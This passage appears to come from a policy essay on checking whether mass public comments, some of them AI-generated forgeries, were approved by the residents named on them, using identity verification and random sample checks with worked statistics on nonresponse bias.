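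The most serious limit of verifying identity is that it doesn't show whether the constituent wrote the message or thought about it. A verified resident can approve a letter she hasn't read, on a subject she has never considered. Her agent might even use the credential on her phone without telling her, unless the phone requires a fingerprint or code each time. Defenders of verification can reply that it makes somebody responsible for the message, since the office can contact her, ask what she meant and remember if she disowns it. This is a gain, but only if the office can reach her, so an anonymous credential would have to come with a private reply address.

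### Required, optional and sample checks

Requiring proof with every message would make the tally fairly reliable, but it would shut out people without credentials. An optional check would let anyone write and mark the messages that come with proof. Over time, though, the check may become compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues describe an economic argument that when honest people can easily prove something good about themselves, others start to treat a lack of proof as a bad sign. They present this as an advantage when the message comes from an agent with no trustworthy person behind it, but it would be unfair to a resident who has no passport. An office could limit the harm by publishing separate totals for confirmed and unconfirmed messages and reading the arguments in both.

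In a sample check, staff pick some senders at random after the messages arrive and ask whether they approved their messages. Senders don't have to do anything extra when they write. Suppose an office receives 20,000 letters, 60% of them from people who hadn't consented. If staff contact 200 senders and everyone answers truthfully, about 120 will say they didn't approve the letter. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the office could be confident that between 53% and 67% of the letters lacked consent. If only 2% of the letters were forged, a sample of 200 would still have a 98% chance of including at least one forgery.

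But many people won't answer. The next table assumes that people who consented and people who didn't are equally likely to reply. The last column shows the possible range of the true share among the 200, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered.

| Share who answer | Say they did not consent | Say they did | Possible share without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
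| 90% | 108 | 72 | 54% to 64% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 30% to 80% |
| 3%, as at the air district | 4 | 2 | 2% to 99% |

Contacting more people doesn't solve this. If staff wrote to 2,000 senders and 10% replied, they would get 120 denials and 80 confirmations, the same as from a sample of 200 in which everyone replied. But the share of all 2,000 who would deny the message could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Staff would do better to choose 200 people and ring, write and visit until nearly all of them have answered.

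Even a large number of replies can mislead an office if people who consented to the letters reply at a different rate from those who didn't. Suppose the office asks 200 people, of whom 120 (60%) hadn't consented. If 60% of those 120 reply but only 20% of the other 80 do, the office will receive 72 denials and 16 confirmations and conclude that 82% of the letters were forged. If the response rates are reversed, it will receive 24 denials and 48 confirmations and conclude that 33% were forged.

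*Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* is a public search tool that lets residents look for their names among the comments that the air district received. It can help a person discover a forgery, but most of its users already suspect one. Its records are also incomplete, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a resident's name wasn't used.

Even with a good sample, the office would still have to decide what to do with the other 19,800 letters. If 60% of the batch lacked consent, about 8,000 residents had agreed to write, and throwing out the batch would silence them because of what the organiser did. The office could instead ask everyone in the batch to confirm, and meanwhile report an estimate of 6,600 to 9,400 real supporters. Any argument in the letters would deserve an answer either way.
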